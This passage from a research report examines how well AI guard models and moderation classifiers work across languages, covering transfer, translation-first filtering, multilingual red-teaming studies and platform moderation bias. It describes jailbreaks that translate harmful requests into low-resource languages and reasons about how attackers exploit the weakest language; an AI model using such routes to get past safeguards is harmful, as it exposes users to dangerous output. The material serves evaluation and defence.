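In Thai and Hausa, CREST scored about five points higher than in English on RedTeam2K and five to ten points lower on the mixed tests. The most likely explanation is that CREST flags more text in these languages, whether or not it is harmful. If half the items in JBB-Behaviors are harmful, a classifier that flagged everything would score 67, just below CREST's Thai result. Bansal and Mishra don't publish the false positive rates needed to check this.

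Two further experiments give better evidence that training transfers between languages. A model trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for a model trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained model scored 86.1, compared with 85.6 for a model trained on Sindhi. For these two languages, Hindi examples were about as useful as examples in the language itself, at least on translated tests.

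The other experiment tested whether the groups matter. On six languages from the Indian group, a model trained on Hindi scored 86.3 and one trained on Chinese scored 82.7. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, training on Chinese gave 85.8 and training on Hindi gave 85.1. Training on a related language therefore helped by 3.6 points in the first group but only 0.7 in the second. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that safety training in AI models transfers better between related languages such as Polish and Czech.

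### Translating into English first

A developer can avoid most of these problems by translating every message into English and classifying the translation. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) claim in *X-Guard* that their system, which works this way, covers 132 languages. They extended an open translation model that covered about 50 languages and paired it with a classifier that explains its verdicts in English.

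X-Guard's accuracy on a set of 500 AI responses was 97.2% in English and 70.4% across Google's translations of them into other languages. The miss rate rose from 4% to 35%, and the false positive rate from about 1% to 23%. X-Guard translates text into English before classifying it, so nearly all of this loss must come from translation, either Google's in creating the test or X-Guard's back into English.

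Upadhayay and Behzadan trace several of X-Guard's lowest scores to translation failures. They suspect that adding so many languages to a small model made it worse at each one, but they didn't test this. Translations scored 19 on BLEU (a 0–100 measure of overlap with a reference translation) in the newly added languages, against 40 in the original ones. Detection can also be weak in a language with plenty of data, since X-Guard scored 70.4% in French, where Llama Guard 3 scored 87.2%. X-Guard may do worse on real messages, because its translator was trained on Google's translations, the same kind of text as in the test.

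Other translators do better. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, used toxic and harmless texts that people had written and labelled in 17 languages. In 13 of 16 languages, translating first beat the best available classifier that had not been trained on the same kind of text as the test. Against classifiers that had, it won in only three of seven. The researchers picked the best combination of translator and classifier after seeing the results, which favours translation because it had more combinations. With fixed classifiers, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages.

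The benefit was smallest in languages with little text and poor translation, where developers would most want it. Some AI models also refused to translate toxic messages. Extra training in translation reduced these refusals in every language but worsened detection in some lower-resource ones.

### Comparing the repairs

| | Training on more languages | Relying on transfer | Translating first |
|---|---|---|---|
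| Accuracy | F1 rose from 64.2 to 81.7 with labels in nine languages (Joshi and colleagues) | F1 fell by 4 to 13 points in six untrained languages (*IndicGuard*) | Won in 13 of 16 languages (*Translate, then Detect*), but X-Guard lost 27 points of accuracy |
| Cost | Labelled or translated examples for every language | No new examples, only tests | A translator running on every message |
| Delay | None added | None added | The classifier waits for the translation |
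| Added errors | Bad translations and labels in the training data | Weak languages that nobody notices; too many flags | Mistranslation, refusals and lost slang |

Where good translation software exists, translating the training data is usually better than translating live messages before classifying them. The developer pays for the translation once, people can check a sample, and a few bad examples among thousands do little damage. When software translates live messages, each serious mistake can lead to a wrong decision about a user. Translating live messages makes more sense for an operator who can't retrain the guard model, or who already has a strong English classifier for a specialised policy.

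OmniGuard is a faster way to rely on transfer. It took 0.04 seconds to classify a test set that took Llama Guard 3 about 87 seconds, because it uses internal representations that the AI model has already computed. Hassan and Hossain point out a limit of methods of this kind: a company that reaches its AI model through an online service usually can't access those representations.

### When a vendor can list an untrained language

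A vendor has good reason to expect safety training to transfer to a language missing from the safety data if the underlying model was trained on plenty of text in that language and the safety data includes a close relative in the same script. For example, CREST was trained on Spanish but not Galician, and its average F1 in Galician is within half a point of its F1 in English. A vendor could reasonably list such a language after testing the guard model on harmful and harmless items in it, as long as the vendor marks the language as untrained.

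The test is necessary because these conditions don't predict the result well enough. Nepali and Konkani are both related to Hindi and Marathi, which are in IndicGuard's training data, and people commonly write all four in the same script. IndicGuard nevertheless scored 83.9 on Nepali prompts and 75.3 on Konkani ones. Icelandic is related to English and German and uses the Latin alphabet, but on the mixed Aegis test CREST scored seven points lower in Icelandic than in English. (Bansal and Mishra blame its complex word forms and fragmentation, without testing either.)

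Results from a few held-out languages can't show how well a classifier works in the rest of a long list either. CREST has no separate published score for most of the 87 languages it is said to support without training on them. Until Repello AI tests those languages, the claim that CREST "supports 100 languages" is a prediction for most of the list.

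## Red-teaming of whole systems and the advantage to attackers

A harmful prompt that gets past a guard model may still do no damage, because the AI model can refuse it or a second guard model can catch the response. Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to draw harmful output from a system, can measure how much gets past all of these defenses. But many red-teaming studies test an AI model with no guard model attached, so they are weaker evidence about vendors' claims of language coverage than they may seem.

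### What each kind of test can show

Suppose a vendor claims that its guard model covers Swahili. Testing the guard model alone checks the claim directly by measuring recall and the false positive rate in Swahili. Testing the AI model alone can't check the claim, but it shows how much depends on the claim being true. A weak guard model does limited damage if the AI model refuses 99% of harmful Swahili requests, but if the AI model answers half of them, the guard model is the main protection.

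Testing the whole system shows what Swahili speakers and attackers encounter. A good result doesn't confirm the vendor's claim to cover Swahili, because the AI model may have refused everything the guard model missed. A harmful answer means that every layer failed on that request, but it doesn't show how often each one fails.

Testers can separate the guard model's effect from the AI model's own by running the same requests with and without the guard model. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) uses this design to test an input filter, with English prompts translated into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. If an AI model gives 30 harmful answers to 100 requests without the filter and 12 with it, the filter has stopped 60% of the requests that would otherwise have got harmful answers. Its recall on all 100 could be higher or lower, because the requests that get harmful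 answers may also be the hardest to recognise.

Results for AI models are still indirect evidence about guard models. Sabadin and colleagues point out that generating and moderating text safely both depend on recognising harm in the language of the input. Many guard models are also retrained versions of general AI models.

### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised a red-teaming exercise in late 2024. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asian countries, tested four AI models for cultural bias. The experts worked in English and in a regional language, such as Thai or Korean, and wrote as ordinary users rather than attackers. One model wrote a story about three Singaporean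 prisoners and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug offender a Malay name.

Participants flagged responses they considered biased, and annotators decided whether to uphold each flag:

| | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that participants flagged | 829 | 1,380 |
| Responses that annotators upheld as biased | 408 | 927 |
| Share upheld | 49.2% | 67.2% |

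IMDA takes the difference as a sign that safeguards against bias are weaker in regional languages other than Mandarin and Hindi. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the percentages aren't failure rates, because the totals leave out the responses that nobody flagged. Staff linked to IMDA scored the English responses, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language, so stricter scoring in English could have produced some of the gap. IMDA adds that the participants' command of each language affected the results.

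The exercise has little bearing on claims of language coverage. It tested AI models, and a guard model that screens for crime and violence would probably allow the story about the prisoners in any language.

The next challenge, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), came closer to testing whole systems. More than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. One app resisted 58 techniques over 1.09 hours in English but revealed its data immediately in Khmer. This single comparison can't establish a failure rate for Khmer or show which part of the app failed. The apps also sometimes protected their data and sometimes revealed it in reply to the same prompt, so a system that passes once in Khmer may fail on the next try.

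An IMDA official quoted in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* extends the warning to scripts and regional slang, which fits the results for romanised Bengali.

### Joint tests in ten languages

The international network of AI safety institutes has run three joint exercises. According to an outline from Korea AISI, the first tested one AI model on general abilities and the second compared safety across languages. The third, described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, tested AI agents.

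The network first described the language exercise in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The institutes tested the models Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Native speakers translated the prompts or checked machine translations, and people at the institutes graded the answers.

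On average, the graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, though the report doesn't specify which model was which. Every language was within about 10–15% of the English result. Results were weakest on jailbreaks, where only about half of the answers in Japanese, Korean and Swahili were acceptable for at least one model. English wasn't always the safest language, since on privacy it scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

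An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, so some of the gap may reflect poor language skills rather than harm. When asked in Telugu whether a named man was somebody's father, one model produced an incoherent biography of a film star. The exercise also used a single run per language, few annotators, and only part of the prompts for some languages. On the Cantonese subset, the models failed only in English about as often as they failed only in Cantonese.

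The most useful result for future tests concerns the AI judge. A third AI model graded the same answers, and its verdicts differed from the human ones at these rates:

| Language | Answers with different verdicts (%) |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9 |
| Telugu | 15.0 |
| Mandarin | 10.6 |
| Farsi | 8.9 |
| French | 8.3 |
| Korean | 6.7 |
| Each of the other four | 5 or less |

Most often, an answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful content, and the AI judge accepted it. An automated test would have made the AI models look safer than they were. In Japanese, the judge disagreed with people by more than the gap between languages that the exercise was meant to measure.

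### A large study in which English was often weakest

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford used an AI judge, which let them work at a much larger scale. They ran each of the 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages on 61 model configurations, which gave about 1.9 million responses. Each configuration is an AI model with a particular setting for how random its output is.

All 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's and two of the five for Anthropic's Claude failed more often in English than in any other language tested. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, while OpenAI's GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The total of 22 configurations exaggerates how widespread the reversal is, because the researchers used up to four settings per model and the 22 probably represent only six or seven models.

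Incomprehension doesn't explain the result for Grok. Only about 2.2% of its responses showed that it hadn't understood the prompt, and after a correction for these, its failure rate in English was still 6 to 9 points higher than in any lower-resource language. On a second set of prompts, XSafety, 22 configurations were again worst in English, this time out of 53. Eight of the Grok configurations were no longer in this group, but it included eight GPT configurations.

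To separate the possible causes of a failure, Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the kind used to score school exams:

P(safe answer) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The AI model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the language's general difficulty is γ, and τ is any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The term α sets how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

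Suppose α is 1, θ is 3, β is 1 and the other terms are zero. The chance of a safe answer is then 88%. If τ rises to 1.5 because the prompt works differently in Javanese, the chance drops to 62%, although neither the AI model's general safety nor the general difficulty of Javanese has changed. A single failure rate for Javanese would combine these causes.

The researchers found six severe mistranslations among the 50 largest values of τ, including one that changed "hot-wire a car" to "warm a car". Native speakers found at least notable problems in 106 of the 945 translations they rated (11%), even though people were supposed to have translated the prompts. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ.

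The English prompts have problems too. An AI model rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless. One of these asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details, yet a model being tested gets credit for safety if it refuses to answer.

### Bypass rates in 79 languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten AI models in English and 78 lower-resource languages. The study reports a bypass rate, the share of harmful requests handled safely in English that get a harmful answer in another language. This rate averaged 21.9% for the best model and 44.4% for the worst.

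The study seems to come from Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual evaluations. Welo Data's *Global Security Blind Spots* has nearly the same title and covers the same number of languages. Its *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* also describes ten AI models and reports more than 210,000 outputs in total, or about 266 prompts per model and language. The company has a commercial interest in showing that untested languages are dangerous, which is a reason to want independent checks, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. Independent checks are especially desirable because software did the translation and grading, with people checking samples.

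Welo Data reports that unsafe answers rose by 6 to 25 percentage points outside English for most of the AI models. The bypass rates look higher because they measure something else. Suppose a tester sends an AI model 100 harmful requests in English and in language L:

| | Harmful answer in L | Safe answer in L |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer in English | 12 | 8 |
| Safe answer in English | 20 | 60 |

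The unsafe rate is 20% in English and 32% in L, a rise of 12 points. The bypass rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%, which excludes the eight requests that were harmful only in English.

A bypass rate can be high when there is no language gap. If an AI model gave harmful answers to one in five harmful requests, at random and equally often in every language, its bypass rate would be 20%. An attacker would gain nothing by switching language, because asking again in English would work equally well. Readers therefore need the unsafe rates in both languages as well as the bypass rate.

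Migone also found that nine of the ten AI models changed rank when the calculation used a different rule for which requests to include, although the three rules were meant to estimate the same quantity. One reason may be that each AI model handles a different set of requests safely in English. The calculation for a cautious AI model includes difficult requests that are dropped from a lax one's because it failed them in English. A buyer shouldn't use these rankings to choose between AI models.

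The results by language family also need careful reading. Welo Data found 60–90% higher odds of an unsafe answer in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages than in lower-resource Indo-European ones, which would raise a 20% unsafe rate to about 29–32%. Migone warns that the ranking of the families is confounded with degenerate translations. Differences between AI models in how they handled the families remained after every control.

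### Refusal signals in four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked inside AI models for an explanation. Their dataset, LoDNA, contains harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected Google's translations of English questions, then wrote a second version of each to fit the local culture.

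An AI model trained to refuse harmful English requests represents them differently from harmless ones. The researchers averaged its internal numbers for each kind of request and took the difference, r. They then calculated how much of the English difference reappeared in another language, L:

retained signal = (r in English · r in L) / (r in English · r in English) × 100%

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The retained signal would be 100% if the Hausa difference were identical to the English one, about zero if the two were unrelated, and negative if they pointed in opposite directions.

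The signal for the translated questions was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of AI model and language, and negative in six of them. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%. The local versions gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural references weren't the main problem.

This evidence concerns internal signals, not harmful answers, and the two seem only loosely connected. All three AI models retained almost no signal in Hausa, yet their average probability of giving a standard refusal was about 3.6% in Hausa and only 0.2% in each of the other three languages. These probabilities may understate how often the models refuse, because a refusal can take many forms and the models often repeated themselves or switched languages. The models were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

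*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) argues that an AI model uses one internal refusal signal across languages, but limits this conclusion to languages in which the model already refuses reliably. Oppong and colleagues studied languages for which models of this size have had no explicit safety training, so both papers may be right. A vendor that builds a guard model on one of these models shouldn't expect its English refusal training to work in Hausa.

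### Why the findings conflict

Results differ between AI models, as those for Grok and GPT show, but also between studies of the same model. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the same model gave unsafe responses to at most 8 of 75 requests in Yoruba (11%) and to none in English.

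The two papers used different requests and different judges. The first translated the responses into English and used WildGuard to assess them. The second used the 1B version of Llama Guard 3, which is a guard model, and no Yoruba speaker checked its labels. If the guard model missed harmful responses in Yoruba, the AI model would look safer than it was. A red-teaming study that uses a guard model as its judge can therefore have the same gaps in language coverage that it should help to find.

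The definition of failure matters as much as who judges it. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six AI models with 400 harmful prompts in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The models refused up to 69% of the prompts in English but as few as 0% in Yoruba, because they often didn't understand the Yoruba. Counting refusals would therefore make the models look unsafe in Yoruba, while counting harmful answers could make them look safe.

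*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that low rates of harmful responses came from both refusal and incomprehension. The study tested ten AI models in seven languages, all with access to external tools. When the models answered harmful requests without using a tool, an average of 2.0% of responses were harmful, but the rate for Google's Gemma 4 31B in Igbo was 24.5%.

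Direct requests and jailbreaks can also give opposite results. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), GPT-4o answered between 3% and 8% of direct harmful requests unsafely in each of ten languages. Under one kind of jailbreak, a 70B Llama model gave unsafe answers to 47.5% of requests in English, 23.5% in Spanish and 92% in Turkish. Turkish was the weakest language in that test, weaker than Swahili or Telugu, so an operator can't find the weakest language just by looking for the one with the least data.

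*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found that jailbreaks could work less well outside English. One model's refusal rate for jailbreaks was 41 points higher in Bengali than in English. When models did answer, their responses were less harmful than in English, apparently because they were worse at following long, complicated prompts in other languages. A length limit also cut off more of the non-English answers. Direct requests, by contrast, mostly led to more harmful answers outside English.

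Adapting requests to the local culture doesn't have a consistent effect either. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), culturally adapted requests succeeded more often than plain translations against one AI model in every language shown, but less often against most of the other models in most languages.

Some of the disagreement comes from changes over time. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, found that translating harmful requests into lower-resource languages raised the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. That result made the problem widely known, but it describes a 2023 model. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) concludes that plain translation no longer works well against the commercial models it tested, although more elaborate attacks do.

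### The weakest language and the chain of defences

The 79% for GPT-4 is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of several languages. This fairly reflects the position of an attacker, who can pick the language with the weakest protection, while ordinary users need protection in the language they speak. For an attacker, the lowest recall therefore matters more than the average.

Attackers aren't limited to the languages on a vendor's list. If a guard model supports 20 languages but the chatbot behind it answers in 100, an attacker can use whichever of the 100 is least protected.

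Several layers of defence can make the difference between languages much larger. Consider an invented system in which a harmful answer reaches the user only if all three layers fail:

| | English | Weakest language |
|---|---|---|
| Input guard model misses the request | 10% | 40% |
| AI model gives a harmful answer | 10% | 30% |
| Output guard model misses the answer | 10% | 40% |
| All three happen | 0.1% | 4.8% |

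The last row comes from multiplying the three chances:

0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.048

Each layer is three or four times as likely to fail in the weakest language as in English, but the whole system is 48 times as likely to fail. An average across languages would hide this difference. If the service accepted 20 languages and the other 18 matched English, the average failure rate would be about 0.3%.

This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, so that a miss by the input guard model doesn't change the other two layers' chances of failing. Real layers probably don't fail independently. An operator may use the same guard model to check both inputs and outputs, or use two that were trained on the same translated data. If the output guard model misses the answers to exactly the 40% of requests that the input guard model misses, the chance of success is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. At worst it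 would be 30%, if both guard models missed every request that the AI model would answer.

Dependence can also help the defender. A request may get past the input guard model because it is garbled, in which case the AI model may not understand it either. The product of the three failure rates would then overstate the danger. Only a test of the whole system can show which effect is stronger.

Attackers can also try more than once. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give at least one success with probability

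1 − (1 − 0.048)¹⁰ ≈ 39%

compared with about 1% in English. Repeating the same text wouldn't achieve this, because a guard model usually gives it the same verdict each time. But Zhang and colleagues found that AI models gave less consistent answers in lower-resource languages, so one refusal there is weaker evidence of safety than it would be in English.

### Spoiled requests and unusable answers

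Attackers who don't speak the weakest language must translate their requests, and a bad translation may lose the harmful meaning. These numbers may therefore overstate the attackers' advantage, but bad translation is not a reliable protection. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced MultiJail, found slightly more unsafe answers with machine translation (11.15%) than with human translation (10.19%).

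Bad machine translation seemed to hold attackers back in isiXhosa and isiZulu, making AI models look safer in those languages than they were. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* found that attack success rates rose by 28.6% and 30.6% in the two languages when human translators replaced software. Better translation software removes this protection, which never applied to attackers who speak the language.

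The answers may also be useless. Vij and colleagues report that invented or meaningless text was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. If only a quarter of the harmful answers in the hypothetical example were usable, the attacker's chance would fall from 4.8% to 1.2%. That would still be 12 times the English figure, assuming every English answer was usable. This would most hinder attackers who want reliable technical instructions, since a short threat or scam message needs only a few fluent sentences.

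This protection also shrinks as AI models learn more languages. Oppong and colleagues describe a Mistral model complying with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. The riskiest combination is an AI model that works well in a language and a guard model that doesn't. An operator that upgrades its AI model should therefore test its guard model again, even if the guard model hasn't changed.

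### Blocking unsupported languages

If a guard model is weak in one language, the operator can refuse all messages in that language. In the invented example, this would remove the 4.8% route and leave the attacker with the next-weakest language.

Blocking a language harms its speakers, for whom the false positive rate becomes 100%. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, the operator rejects 999 harmless messages to stop one harmful one. If Hausa is blocked, a speaker who asks how to cook rice gets no answer, and an attacker can still switch to another language.

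The operator also has to decide which languages to block, and official lists of supported languages are a poor guide. The list for one of the two AI models that Vij and colleagues tested includes only English, although the model could also work in other languages. An operator that followed this list would shut out speakers of all nine other languages in the exercise, including French and Mandarin. An operator that followed Microsoft's list for its content filter would allow about a hundred languages, although Microsoft tested only eight.

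Blocking depends on a language detector, which can misjudge romanised and code-switched text. It might turn away a Hindi speaker who types in Latin letters and let through a message that is half in a blocked language. Checking the prompt's language also doesn't ensure that the response will be in that language. Vij and colleagues saw mixed-language responses in every language they tested except English and French, so the output guard model may receive text in a language the operator meant to block.

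Blocking only dangerous topics in an unsupported language, which sounds fairer, requires the guard model to recognise those topics in a language it handles badly. It is more practical to limit what the system can do. A bank could give Hausa speakers prewritten answers about opening hours and lost cards, deny the AI model access to account data in those conversations, and pass other questions to staff. Where good translation software exists, the bank could also translate messages before classifying them.

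A complete block is easiest to justify when a harmful answer could be catastrophic and people have another way to get help. It is much harder to justify for a health or asylum service whose users may speak no other language.

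## Services in use and unequal treatment of speakers

Once a classifier is in service, its errors may affect speakers of some languages more than others. But companies publish very little about how their guard models perform in live services. The nearest public evidence comes from social media, where platforms have long used classifiers to moderate posts. This evidence does not directly test vendors' claims about language coverage, because posts differ from prompts, platforms enforce their own policies, and human reviewers make some of the decisions. The technologies are converging, however, and Thakur (2025), in *Moderating Quechua Content on Social Media*, notes that many platforms now use large language models to support their moderation.

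### Two gaps and one threshold

Two differences describe how a classifier treats speakers of a language L compared with English speakers:

recall gap = recall in English − recall in L

false positive gap = false positive rate in L − false positive rate in English

A positive gap in recall means speakers of L are less protected, and a positive gap in false positives means the classifier wrongly blocks what they write more often. The table shows both error measures, in percent, for an invented guard model at three thresholds.

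| Threshold | English: recall | English: false positive rate | L: recall | L: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 85 | 2 | 60 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 92 | 5 | 75 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 96 | 10 | 88 | 22 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the recall gap is 17 points and the false positive gap is 5 points, so speakers of L are worse off in both ways. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.3 for L alone, the recall gap shrinks to 4 points but the false positive gap grows to 17. Raising the threshold to 0.7 for L removes the false positive gap but widens the recall gap to 32 points. None of these settings closes both gaps, because the guard model is worse at telling harmful from harmless text in L.

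Suppose speakers of L send 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Lowering the threshold for these speakers from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 130 more harmful messages but wrongly flags 11,880 more harmless ones, about 91 for each additional harmful message caught. That may be acceptable if a flag only sends the message to a human reviewer, but much less so if it blocks the message.

### German text and Perspective API

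Unequal treatment also occurs in higher-resource languages. Google's Jigsaw unit makes Perspective API, the toxicity classifier that scored poorly on Singaporean languages in RabakBench. It supports German and gives each text a score from 0 to 1, the estimated chance that a reader would find the text toxic. Its users have included Reddit, *The New York Times* and *El País*.

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, ran Perspective API on about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries. To test whether German speakers were just ruder, the researchers also machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The median fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Translating Italian tweets into English made almost no difference.

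Machine translation can soften insults, which would make the English versions look milder. To check for this, the researchers translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English and reported similar results. Because both versions were machine translations of the same text, softening is unlikely to explain the whole gap. German also scored higher than English on Wikipedia summaries, which contain few insults to soften.

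The difference could greatly affect moderation. In a sample of 10,000 vaccine tweets, a platform that removed everything above the recommended threshold of 0.7 would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English translation.

A few exact values also kept recurring in the German scores, whereas scores in other languages spread out smoothly. The ten most common values made up more than 10% of the German scores. Nogara and colleagues suspect an internal fault, though they found no link to umlauts or particular words. A separate threshold for German would only partly solve this, since no threshold can separate a harmful text from a harmless one with the same score.

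The study has no human labels for toxicity, so it can't measure recall or the false positive rate. Inflated scores probably cause more wrongful flags for German speakers, but they would also catch more of the toxic German text, so German speakers may be worse off on false positives but better off on recall.

The researchers collected the scores in 2022 and 2023, and Google may have changed the model since. Researchers can check for changes only while the service is running. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users migrate to another tool. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as a lesson about relying on a company's product as research infrastructure. Once the service closes, researchers won't be able to rerun the many studies that used it, including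 comparisons of toxicity in German and other languages. Studies of any guard model that its vendor offers only as a cloud service can become impossible to rerun for the same reason.

### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

In May 2021, violence broke out in Israel and Palestine after protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem. Civil society groups complained to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech and a rise in antisemitic posts. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, recommended that an outside body examine whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, to do this. BSR interviewed staff and affected people, reviewed individual cases and analysed internal data, and published its findings in September 2022.

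BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. In Hebrew, the bigger problem was harmful content that Meta failed to remove. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.

Having no classifier for a language avoids wrongful removals by one, but leaves threats in that language undetected, including threats against people who speak another language. Arabic speakers could therefore be harmed both by wrongful removals of Arabic posts and by missed Hebrew posts that incite violence against Palestinians. BSR found that Meta had also missed Arabic posts inciting violence against Israelis.

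BSR thought Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because the dialect is less common and the training labels came from human reviewers who may not have understood it. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who spoke a different dialect, in which case human review would have repeated the classifier's mistakes instead of correcting them.

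Other causes did not involve classifiers. Meta's policy on dangerous organisations affected Palestinians more because Hamas, which the policy covers, governed Gaza. An employee at one of Meta's contractors added #AlAqsa to a blocklist after confusing an armed group with the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, and Meta hid the hashtag from search results. Cases for review also rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers to keep up.

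A wrongful removal, which a benchmark would count as one false positive, could have lasting effects on the user. Each removal added a strike to the user's account, and strikes could make the account harder to find or its later posts less visible. Meta cancelled a strike if the user won an appeal, but users who never appealed kept theirs.

BSR published no error rates, and its finding about Arabic doesn't establish a false positive gap in the strict sense:

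wrongful removals per user = harmless posts per user × false positive rate

If Arabic speakers posted twice as much during the crisis, they would have had twice as many wrongful removals per user even with the same false positive rate. Meta also had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts in the region broke its rules. The lack of a Hebrew classifier is better established because it doesn't depend on an estimate.

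Meta (2025) reports that it has fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations, including four already completed when the review came out. In November 2024, more than three years after the crisis, it launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and sends it to reviewers likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gives no error rates from before or after the change.

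Meta still counted five recommendations as open in mid-2024. Work on Hebrew classifiers was not among them, and Meta's final update gives no figures for the classifiers' accuracy. Meta has dropped two proposals that would have helped outsiders detect unequal treatment, citing other priorities and limited resources. One would have given users more specific reasons for strikes, and the other would have tracked how much hate speech targets each group, such as Jews or Muslims.

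### Moderation in four lower-resource languages

The name "Arabic" can hide other dialects besides Palestinian Arabic, such as the Maghrebi dialects of North Africa. About 100 million people speak these, according to the Internet Society Foundation's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025).

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights nonprofit, spent 18 months studying how platforms moderate Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. It looked at the whole process, including human review, and found that users experienced moderation differently and inconsistently. Some developed tactics to fight back, which could make detection harder in the long run. For example, if people deliberately misspell ordinary words to avoid wrongful removal, their writing becomes less like the classifier's training text.

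For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages. The researchers argue that the problems come from systemic issues in how automated moderation works, as well as from scarce training data. The interviews can't establish a miss rate for Tamil, but they can identify causes that a test set wouldn't reveal and that a developer may overlook by assuming more data will fix everything.

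### What EU law makes platforms disclose

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish transparency reports. According to the European Commission's summary, these reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation systems. Article 42 adds that platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must give accuracy figures for each of the member states' 24 official languages.

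This is more than any law requires of a vendor that claims to cover a hundred languages, and it should reveal gaps in recall or false positive rates. But the 24 languages don't include Arabic, Turkish or Russian, which millions of people in the EU speak. If a platform treated Arabic speakers in France the way Meta treated Arabic speakers in 2021, the required figures wouldn't show it.

Gaps in language coverage matter because automated systems make most of the moderation decisions on some platforms. Drecksler (2026) reports in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. TikTok's human moderation staff for the EU had shrunk by about 41% since October 2024.

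### Overturned removals on Facebook

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the first half of 2025 and gives an "automation overturn rate" for each of the 24 languages. This is the share of automatically removed content that Meta restored, counting restorations up to one month after the period ended. The table shows a selection of these rates.

| Language | Automation overturn rate (%) |
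|---|---|
| Slovenian | 5.9 |
| Romanian | 6.0 |
| Irish | 6.3 |
| Polish | 9.7 |
| English | 10.7 |
| German | 18.5 |
| Spanish | 20.6 |
| Italian | 23.1 |
| Maltese | 24.7 |

At first sight, Facebook's classifiers make four times as many errors in Maltese as in Slovenian, and do better in Irish than in English. But Meta warns that some restored content was not removed in error and that some errors are never reversed. Leaving aside the restorations that didn't correct an error, the rate is a product of two numbers:

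overturn rate = share of removals that were wrong × share of wrong removals that Meta reversed

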